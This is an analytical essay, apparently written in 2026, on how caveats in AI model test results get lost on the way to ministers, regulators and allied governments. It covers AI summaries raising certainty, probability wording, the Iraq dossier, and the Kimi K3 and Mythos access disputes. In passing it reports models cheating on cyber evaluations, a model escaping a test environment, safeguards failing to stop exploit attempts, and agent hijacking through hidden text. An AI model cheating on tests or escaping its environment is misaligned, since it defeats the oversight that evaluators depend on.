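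All those models are now old. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them newer, on single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had written that lung disease was one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and a model's rewrite gave it as the explanation. When asked only to paraphrase scientific findings, the models changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When asked to rewrite the findings as news, two models changed it about three-quarters of the time. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

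Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. A test result may go through several rewrites between the technical report and a minister's speaking notes, so small changes could add up in the same way. With scientific findings, though, most of the change came in the first round.

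The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model did the judging. It agreed with the average human rating more closely than a typical rater did, but the human raters agreed only weakly with each other. Instructions to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

The part of a report that the model reads also matters. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a single model, tested on a small set of journals, usually rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. In the 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1, the findings lists had the fewest caveats. If an official pastes only such a list into a chatbot, the summary will leave out caveats that appear elsewhere in the report.

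### How readers interpret probability words

Keeping a caveat helps only if the reader understands it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, assigns fixed probabilities to phrases such as "very likely" (above 90%), "likely" (above 66%) and "very unlikely" (below 10%). *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers interpret the phrases that way.

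In one study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which used terms such as "very likely" to express probability. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the terms. Another could open a table of their official meanings at any time. The other two groups saw a range of numbers next to each term, either the panel's own or a narrower one.

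Among volunteers who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those with the table. This test is strict, because a volunteer whose range started at 88% would fail it. But strictness cannot explain why about half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%. People tended to pull both high and low probabilities towards the middle.

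Readers understood probability words better when the numbers were printed right beside them. Later samples from 24 countries showed the same benefit, and the same tendency to interpret the words as closer to 50% than intended. In his advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended printing the numbers throughout, with a narrower range where the data allow, such as "likely (65%–75%)". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* likewise concluded that probability words alone can cause significant misunderstanding.

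Many experts still prefer to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) lists the reasons Canadian intelligence analysts gave. They found it hard to put a number on events they knew little about, feared that a number would look more precise than it was, and worried that managers would use the numbers to score their performance. The first two concerns are reasonable, but giving a range avoids much of the false precision. The third is arguably a reason to use numbers, because they would let someone check whether the advice was any good.

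### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

An official might also leave out a caveat for fear that the minister will stop believing the rest. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, with 4,249 people in four online experiments and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

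In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a range, and some saw it with a note that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the note. The difference between the figure alone and the figure with a range could be due to chance.

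Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the sentence reduced that trust by 0.21. On the BBC website, where readers saw a real article on unemployment, adding a range did not measurably reduce trust in the number or its producers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

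Stating uncertainty therefore reduces trust only slightly if the writer uses numbers, and some reduction is appropriate because people should rely less on an uncertain figure. Two other results are more worrying for people who write briefings. Adding "estimated" did not make people think a figure was more uncertain, although officials use the word all the time. Doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers seem to notice that there is some doubt without working out how much, so the writer may need to explain what the range means for the decision.

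These experiments covered only margins around a figure, not doubts about the quality of the evidence, which van der Bles and colleagues left for future research. In AI testing, those doubts are often the important ones. For example, no range around "3 of 10" can show that the developer had switched off Model X's safeguards.

### Do these results apply to ministers?

None of these studies tested ministers, who differ from the volunteers. Ministers can ask questions and have advisers to explain a paper. They read far more official prose than most people, and may learn what a particular department means by "likely". But they also read quickly, late in the day, and have a stake in the answer.

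The findings on probability words probably apply fairly well to ministers, because people in many countries and languages misread these words in similar ways, and holding office would not obviously prevent that. The findings on trust are less certain to apply. A volunteer loses nothing by believing a wrong figure about tigers, but a minister who repeats a wrong figure in Parliament has to correct it. This could make a minister grateful for caveats, or impatient with officials who never commit themselves.

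*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (CETaS, 2024) reports on a seven-month study by a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute of how British assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and departments handle intelligence that analysts have produced with the help of AI. Decision-makers varied greatly in how much they knew about AI, and were readier to trust AI output when other sources supported it. A caveat about elicitation may therefore be obvious to one reader and meaningless to another. However, the study was about AI as a tool for analysts, not about tests of AI models, and asking officials what they need does not show how they would react to different wordings.

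In the United States, users of intelligence reports complained about unqualified conclusions and the lack of numbers, which contributed to the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 experiment with numerical probabilities. So senior readers do not necessarily prefer false certainty. But an experiment that gives officials different versions of the same AI briefing would provide better evidence than any of this, and it would be fairly cheap to run.

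### Likelihood and confidence

Britain's intelligence analysts already have a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across the government now use an updated version, according to the UK government. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the current terms.

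| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The bands have gaps between them, and no term covers exactly 50%. They also differ from the IPCC's bands. "Likely" starts at 55% on the yardstick but at 66% for the IPCC, and the yardstick's "highly likely" stops at 90%, where the IPCC's "very likely" starts. A minister who gets advice on both climate and security will see similar words with different meanings.

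The claim in the government's guidance that the yardstick "ensures that readers understand a judgement as the analyst intends" is too optimistic, because a similar table did little to help Budescu's volunteers. The British bands may work better, since their designers drew on research into how people ordinarily understand the terms, but printing the range next to each term would be safer than relying on readers to remember it.

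Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best estimate, but confidence in it is low, and a few tosses could change the estimate a lot.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They base this rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Under separate UK government standards, analysts should distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions.

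Model X shows why an AI briefing needs both ideas. It took over the practice network in three of ten attempts, while the best model on sale failed in all ten. Suppose an analyst starts with no view on either model's true success rate and treats every rate as equally probable. The chance that Model X has the higher rate is then

1 − (8 × 9 × 10 × 11)/(19 × 20 × 21 × 22) ≈ 95%.

On the yardstick, that is just about "almost certain". But the calculation assumes that the test was fair to both models. An analyst who knew that the testers had adapted their tools only to Model X could reasonably choose a lower band and also report less than high confidence. The invented finding might then read:

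> Model X is highly likely (80–90%) to be better than the best model on sale at taking over small, undefended networks. We have moderate confidence in this, because we used only one practice network and had adapted our tools to Model X. There is a realistic possibility (40–50%) that criminals will use Model X to break into a British company within six months of its release. We have low confidence in this, because nobody has tested the public version's safeguards. Four days of testing them would raise our confidence.

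If a shortened finding leaves out the confidence rating, a minister might think that UK AISI measured the 40% to 50% probability of an attack, when that estimate rests mostly on assumptions. A minister who sees "low confidence" without the probability might think an attack is unlikely, when the rating means that the true probability could be much higher or lower.

Even professionals find it hard to separate likelihood from confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, warns that confidence levels confuse both analysts and their readers, partly because agencies define confidence differently and the same factors affect both measures. In the example, doubt about the testers' tools affects both the likelihood and the confidence. The plain reason after "because" is probably more useful to a minister than the confidence rating.

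The government expresses intelligence judgements in words because most of them don't rest on quantitative data. That reasoning applies fully to the judgement about criminals. But a test score is already a number, and replacing "3 of 10" with a word from the yardstick would only lose information.

### The Iraq dossier

In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior body that agrees intelligence assessments for ministers. The invasion followed in March 2003, and searches found no weapons stockpiles. The government then appointed a five-member committee to review the intelligence. Its chairman, Butler, presented the committee's report to the press in July 2004 (*The Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004).

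The dossier's main omission was the JIC's warnings about how limited its intelligence was. In March 2002 the committee had described its information on Iraq's weapons programmes as sporadic and patchy. The review called the lack of a comparably clear warning in the dossier "a serious weakness", as Disarmament Diplomacy reported. It also found that the wording may have given the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was, according to RFE/RL (2004).

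The dossier also prominently claimed that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes. It did not explain that the underlying report probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons, so readers could easily think it meant missiles. Omitting that short detail changed what the number meant, much like reporting a Pass@10 score without saying that the model had ten attempts at each task.

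The dossier could produce this effect without any invented claims. The review judged that it went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence, in a phrase quoted by The Independent. The government wanted a public document that would support its case for action against Iraq, and the JIC's name made that document look objective. Some people who drafted key parts lacked the expertise to judge the conclusions. Unlike the JIC's usual readers, the public was not used to the committee's language and limits.

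People close to the intelligence did not necessarily see a problem with the dossier. Sir Richard Dearlove, who ran the Secret Intelligence Service at the time, later told the Iraq Inquiry that even with hindsight he was happy with it as an account of what they had believed (the inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*). A reader who already knows the caveats can supply them from memory and may not notice that they are missing.

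The review recommended a clearer line between assessment and advocacy, and an explanation of the limits of intelligence whenever a government uses it in public debate. It also asked the intelligence agencies to reconsider the language they used for uncertainty. Blair accepted the conclusions in full on the day the review was published, according to the UK government's later report on implementing them, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Sir John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC in 2002, told the Iraq Inquiry that the front page of every JIC assessment since the review had included a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. The box gives doubts about the evidence a fixed place on the page that everyone reads, which the DWP template for submissions does not.

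UK AISI's position resembles that of the Joint Intelligence Committee before the Iraq war in some respects. Ministers can use its scientific reputation to support a policy, most readers cannot see the evidence, and the people who know the evidence best may be poor judges of what an outsider will conclude. A public statement based on a secret test could mislead in the same way as the 2002 Iraq dossier.

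But the Iraq intelligence had a deeper fault than missing caveats. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) describes how the Secret Intelligence Service relied too much on human sources that it had not properly checked. Restoring the dossier's caveats would not have made those sources more reliable. By contrast, another team can repeat a model test, and once a model is on sale, thousands of people can find out whether a claim about it was wrong.

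In the Iraq case, every missing caveat made the threat look larger. In model testing, many caveats are reasons to think a score is too low, so leaving them out makes the model look safer. The dossier also shows what can happen when a government publishes an assessment, not when officials brief a minister in private. Ministers had access to the JIC's own papers, which contained the warnings.

### Writing caveats that survive

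The press release trial suggests putting caveats in the main claim. "Model X took over an undefended practice network in 3 of 10 attempts" contains three. An official who copies that sentence into a shorter paper will probably keep all of them, whereas a separate paragraph on limitations is easy to cut. The past tense also helps because it ties the result to the test.

Writers should give a number or range beside any probability word, and explain what the range means in practice if its width matters. They should state likelihood and confidence separately and give the main reason for any doubt. A fixed box on the first page, like the JIC's, is useful for weaknesses that don't fit in the main claim, such as an untested set of safeguards.

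If an AI model wrote the summary, someone still needs to compare each claim with the full technical report, even if the model was asked to be accurate. They should look for missing numbers and for results that have turned into recommendations. Scientists also approve exaggerated press releases, so the best check may come from pairing a researcher who knows the test with someone who doesn't and can explain back what the text seems to claim.

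Every added caveat takes up space and attention. A minister with five minutes may remember only two points from a page, and could remember the sixth caveat instead of the one that matters. The trial by Adams and colleagues found no loss of news coverage, but that does not resolve the problem, because journalists can skip a sentence they don't need and the trial did not measure what readers remembered. Long lists of caveats can also protect the author more than they inform the reader, since the author can later point to the one that turned out to be important.

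The objection is a good reason to choose caveats carefully, but it does not justify dropping them all. Some add only a few words, such as "practice" before "network" or "in 3 of 10 attempts" in place of "can". Caveats that need a whole sentence are harder to fit, but if one might change the decision, such as that nobody has tested the safeguards, the author should probably cut some background to make room for it.

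## How results reach security agencies, regulators and other governments

Security agencies, regulators and allied governments may need a test result as much as a minister does. Testers can let another body's experts read the raw record of the test, write joint advice with that body, or send it a finished summary. A body that gets only the summary has to rely on the caveats the author kept, and can't check the raw record for any that the testers missed.

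### Experts who read the raw record

In the o1 test of 2024, US AISI brought in hacking experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian government systems and critical infrastructure, and the National Security Agency (NSA), an American military intelligence agency that specialises in communications and computer systems. According to US AISI and UK AISI, these experts and US AISI's own experts read transcripts from o1 and the reference models. Each transcript records one attempt at a task, with every command the model gave and what came back. The experts gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for "real-world tasks and workflows of concern".

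The benchmark measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition. Some took under ten minutes and others took many hours. These times may not be comparable between competitions, because team sizes differed. They also don't show whether a real attacker would ever need to solve such a puzzle. People who deal with real intrusions can judge that better, but some of what they know is secret, so they may have to give their verdict without the reasons.

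A score also does not show how the model got its answer. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake while booking it, which nobody would notice without looking at every step. A score can also miss cheating, which UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that comes across the answer in a stray file could get the same score as one that breaks into the system, but their transcripts would look quite different.

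US AISI ran each of five models ten times on each of 40 challenges, which produced 2,000 transcripts of up to 100 messages. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 330 hours to read them all. The experts therefore probably read a selection, and a reviewer who sees mostly successes will be more impressed than one who sees mostly failures.

The experts' opinions can also easily be lost when results are passed on. The list of findings at the start of the report's hacking chapter includes o1's scores but none of these opinions, so an official who copied the list would leave out the experts' judgement on whether the tasks resembled real attacks.

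### The US taskforce on national security testing

CISA and the NSA both belong to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which US AISI set up on 20 November 2024, four weeks before it published the o1 report. NIST announced the taskforce in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. US AISI chaired it, and the other founding members were the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop new tests, assess national security risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses. Their remit covered nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons.

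The arrangement lets each agency contribute knowledge that the testers lack. A nuclear laboratory, for example, can tell whether a model's answer about weapons is dangerous or just sounds expert, but might be unable to explain the difference to anyone without a security clearance.

In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) said one of the taskforce's goals was to distribute findings to "key partners" in the national security community. Some agencies may therefore take part in the tests while others get only the findings. By May the taskforce had members from more than 10 agencies, though NIST did not name the new ones.

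That month CAISI also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Evaluators from across government could take part through the taskforce, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified environments, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models* described the taskforce as new, although it was 18 months old.

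The taskforce then lost influence. The Commerce Department removed the description of the three agreements from its website before the end of May, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the government will classify that process and that the NSA's director will make the final decision on each model. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, in a story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

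By August the NSA had a key role in the new voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An intelligence agency now decides which models count as dangerous, and CAISI, the civilian body that used to publish results, has much less influence. The taskforce may still exist, and the same NSA and CISA experts may be doing the work.

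### Joint advice with the National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on how to protect their computer systems. In spring 2026 UK AISI published a blog post, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, about its work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. In September 2025 the two bodies had also worked together to examine whether the methods security researchers use to report software flaws could help with flaws in AI safeguards.

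UK AISI can measure whether a model finds a flaw in a practice network, while the NCSC knows how common such flaws are in real companies and how quickly companies fix them. In the invented Model X example, UK AISI's network test estimated only the chance that an attack succeeds, so the number of weak targets had to come from somebody else. Partners who write a report together can add such missing information before they publish it.

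Advice of this kind is likely to convey the practical conclusion better than the scores. A hospital's IT manager needs to know what to do, and a Pass@10 figure will not help much with that. But the manager can't tell from a recommendation whether it is based on one test or twenty. Joint authors could solve this by linking each recommendation to the technical report, if there is a public one.

When two bodies have to agree on a text, vague wording is the easiest way to settle a disagreement, as it is during clearance inside a department. Readers would learn more if both bodies explained why they disagreed.

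### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while developers keep closed-weight models on computers they control.

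The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack systems during their tests. Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House of Representatives committee on competition with China, quoted this finding in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026).

A security agency needs the findings on both capability and safeguards, because a model somewhat weaker than the leading American models may be more useful to a criminal if it never refuses. UK AISI's one-sentence description on its blog includes only the capability gap, and Khanna's letter quotes only the safeguards finding, so an official who read only the blog would get quite a different impression from one who read only the letter.

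The finding also changed within Khanna's letter. The institutes had written that the safeguards "did not prevent" attempts during their evaluations, and Khanna quoted this accurately on the first page. On the second page, he still attributed the finding to the institutes' evaluation, but wrote that the guardrails "do" not prevent such attempts and dropped the closing words that limited the finding to the tests. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this kind of shift from past to present tense as overgeneralisation in AI summaries, and people do it too. Both versions of the finding concern what the model attempted, not whether it succeeded.

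Khanna added that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. That claim came from an outside researcher, not the institutes.

It is doubtful whether this was a pre-deployment test. Khanna dates the model's release to late July but cites a news story about it from 17 July, and UK AISI's blog lists the assessment among posts from 23 July. That may depend on whether "release" means the first public access or the day people could download the model.

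Whether a model is open or closed affects what a government can do with a test result. When testers find a problem in an unreleased closed model, they can ask its developer to fix it before release. Once an open model is released, the developer can't recall the copies, and users can retrain them to weaken any safeguards. The most useful advice at that point is probably a warning to people who defend networks. American pre-release reviews would not have covered Kimi K3 because they apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

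The word "preliminary" in the title is a useful caveat because it appears whenever somebody cites the document by name, but it doesn't indicate what might change. For example, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models could look larger or smaller under a different limit on computing power. UK AISI reported in a separate study that raising the usual limits changes agents' measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

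### DeepSeek and the framing of Chinese models

In 2025, CAISI also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. DeepSeek had already released the models, so this was not a pre-deployment test either. NIST's March 2026 slides show how political purposes can affect the way an institute presents such results.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to study Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of whether they align with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points and censorship. One of the two items under the slides' heading for Chinese models is "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". Testers can count how often a model repeats a claim, but "advance" also suggests that the developer intended this or that readers came to believe the claim, and a count can't establish either.

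Another slide concerns agent hijacking, in which hidden text in an email or web page tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The body of the slide says that CAISI can compare how vulnerable American and Chinese models are, but the captions are less neutral. The first says that CAISI's system finds strong attacks against leading models, and the second adds that it shows "how much more vulnerable" Chinese models are. An official who repeated only the second could leave a minister thinking that American models resist hijacking, when the first suggests that strong attacks work on leading models generally.

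CAISI also has an interest in the comparison. Its focus areas in the slides include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, and tracking competition with China. A foreign government should therefore look at the methods before relying on the headline result, though CAISI's interest doesn't make its results wrong, and Chinese models may well be easier to hijack. Outsiders can try to repeat tests on models that DeepSeek has released, which they can't do with an unreleased American model.

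UK AISI has used a more neutral measure, how many months open models trail closed ones. In July 2026 it reported that the open models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An official could still report only that Chinese models remain behind, or only that they are catching up, but a reader who has both ranges can see that both are true.

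Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. He asked the Commerce Secretary to say by 1 September whether CAISI would test for these in future. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models in general. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that more published research from CAISI would help American companies that build models and benchmarks.

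A White House spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal in reply that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together", but she did not address the substance. The White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press in November.

In June, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the halt would last while officials implemented the executive order. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on NIST's website a month later, so there was at least one exception. Officials may have been more willing to publish results about a Chinese model, or they may have published because UK AISI, the British partner, could post the assessment on its own site.

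### Bodies that get only a summary

Most regulators probably belong in this group. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the UK government wants regulators to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A financial regulator, for instance, would look at a bank's chatbot, not the model behind it. When UK AISI tests a model, the regulator has to work out whether the bank uses that model, with which safeguards, and whether an attacker could reach it.

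A summary of test results can help a regulator if the writer knows what the regulator oversees. For example, a financial regulator can do little with "Model X is better at hacking than earlier models", but if it reads "Model X found known flaws in unpatched systems, so firms that delay updates face more risk", it can ask every bank how quickly it installs updates. The regulator can't check the claim against the test transcripts and may not know which caveats the writer left out, so the summary should name a tester whom the regulator can call.

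Even elected representatives can find it hard to question the testers. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to UK AISI's director on 7 September 2026 that it had asked in July to meet the institute and got no confirmation until that week. The institute then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. Regulators may get quicker replies, but a summary is much less useful if its readers have to wait two months to ask what it means.

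Many foreign governments also depend on summaries. After UK AISI published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners. Britain and Germany published a joint statement on AI safety on 30 June. If UK AISI loses access to a model, these partners may lose their best independent account of it.

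### Why different readers get different versions

Secrecy rules affect which results each reader can see. Governments classify information that could help an enemy, such as an unknown software flaw or what an intelligence agency knows about a hacking group. Developers want to protect details of unreleased products. NIST's slides describe agreements that let CAISI and developers share results confidentially to help the developers improve their safeguards. Other agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks, whose owners presumably don't want the questions to leak.

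The table shows how the invented result for Model X might look to different readers.

| Reader | Version of the finding | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Security agency staff with clearance | Model X took over an undefended practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, using a flaw that a hostile state also exploits | Little, if they can also read the transcripts |
| The developer | Model X took over an undefended practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, with transcripts | That a hostile state exploits the flaw |
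| A regulator without clearance | Model X can take over some poorly protected networks | How often it succeeded, and through which flaw |
| The public | UK AISI tested Model X and gave its findings to the developer | Whether there was a problem at all |

All four versions are accurate, but their readers would probably disagree about how urgent the problem is, and those with clearance can't explain why. An editor who removes secret details may also remove caveats in the same paragraph that need not be secret, such as the absence of defenders in the test. These caveats are more likely to reach everyone if authors write them as separate, unclassified sentences from the start.

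The American executive order goes further by classifying the test itself. Hickok accepts that this stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and that the public cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. She adds that some of a model's developers and many people who protect critical infrastructure may not learn the results because they lack clearance.

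That last group matters most for safety because it runs the systems an attacker would target. Officials could tell its members which weaknesses to fix without revealing how the test works, and nothing in Hickok's account suggests that the order forbids this.

Efforts to get the rules published have had little success. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

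### The dispute over British access

An allied government may not even get a summary if it can't access the model and its partner doesn't share its test results. Britain faced that possibility in September 2026.

Earlier that year, on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. UK AISI had tested both models before they launched.

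Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in a security programme called Project Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model first, although similar American organisations had access (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic did not say why, and gave the European Union's cyber security agency only the older Mythos 5.

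Named officials have confirmed only part of what followed. In September UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. He also repeated Anthropic's explanation that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, he also said that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to models before release.

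The claims about the White House come from anonymous sources. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. An unnamed senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said UK AISI continued to work closely with both companies.

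In October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. It is unclear whether Britain ever lost access, because Narayan used the word "retain" while LBC's headline uses "reinstates".

The request was probably real, since sources in both governments described it. But LBC called it a "ban", whereas Politico had described a delay until after American tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also opened by reporting that UK AISI "won't be granted access" to the companies' new models, and explained the condition a few paragraphs later. A delay can have the same effect as a ban if the model goes on sale in the meantime, but it calls for a different response from British ministers, who could ask for a faster American review.

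The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to assess. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits the policy only if American testers went first each time.

The only model Narayan named in his announcement was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google makes, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore doesn't show that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any other model those companies had supposedly held back. He was also cautious about the future. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

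### Advice without a test

UK AISI can still advise ministers about a model it hasn't tested. It can read the developer's own safety report, though this means relying on the company that wants to sell the model. It can also ask CAISI, since NIST's slides list UK AISI among the partners that have agreements with CAISI on access and confidential sharing of results. British officials would then be reading somebody else's summary, with the same disadvantages that regulators have now. If the model is on sale, UK AISI can test the public version, but the safeguards may limit what it learns about the model's capabilities. Mythos 5.1 had no public version to test, because only approved partners could use it.

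Earlier results are probably the best guide to a new version. New versions are usually at least as capable as their predecessors, and UK AISI's trend in the length of hacking tasks supports this. The trend can help forecast the capabilities of models in general, but it is little help in predicting the safeguards on a particular model, which a developer can strengthen or relax between versions. Mythos 5.1, for example, had relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro.

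Suppose that Model Y replaces the invented Model X and UK AISI has no access to it. An honest briefing might read:

> UK AISI has not tested Model Y. Its predecessor, Model X, took over an undefended practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. Model Y is highly likely (80–90%) to be at least as good at this, because new versions usually are. We have low confidence about how much better it is, and we do not know whether its safeguards work. We recommend asking the US government this week for its test results. The NCSC should also remind small companies to install security updates now, which they need to do however capable Model Y is.

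The opening sentence matters most because without it, a minister could easily take the 3 in 10 as a result for Model Y. The recommendation about updates doesn't depend on a test, so the government can follow it at once. A request to delay Model Y would be much harder to defend, because the developer could correctly reply that nobody in the British government had any evidence about the model.

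## The April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, from test to ministers' letter

Outsiders can trace one test result from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to a letter signed by ministers. The model tested was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, five months before it released Mythos 5.1, the model at the centre of the access dispute. On 13 April, UK AISI published a web summary of its hacking tests, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two days later, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cited the tests in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). On 21 April, Ofcom, the communications regulator, also cited them in a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026).

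The advice behind these documents is unpublished, so outsiders can see how the wording changed but not who changed it or why.

### When UK AISI had access

UK AISI's summary gives the date of Anthropic's announcement but not the date testing began. The summary came out six days after the announcement, so in principle the institute could have done all its testing in between.

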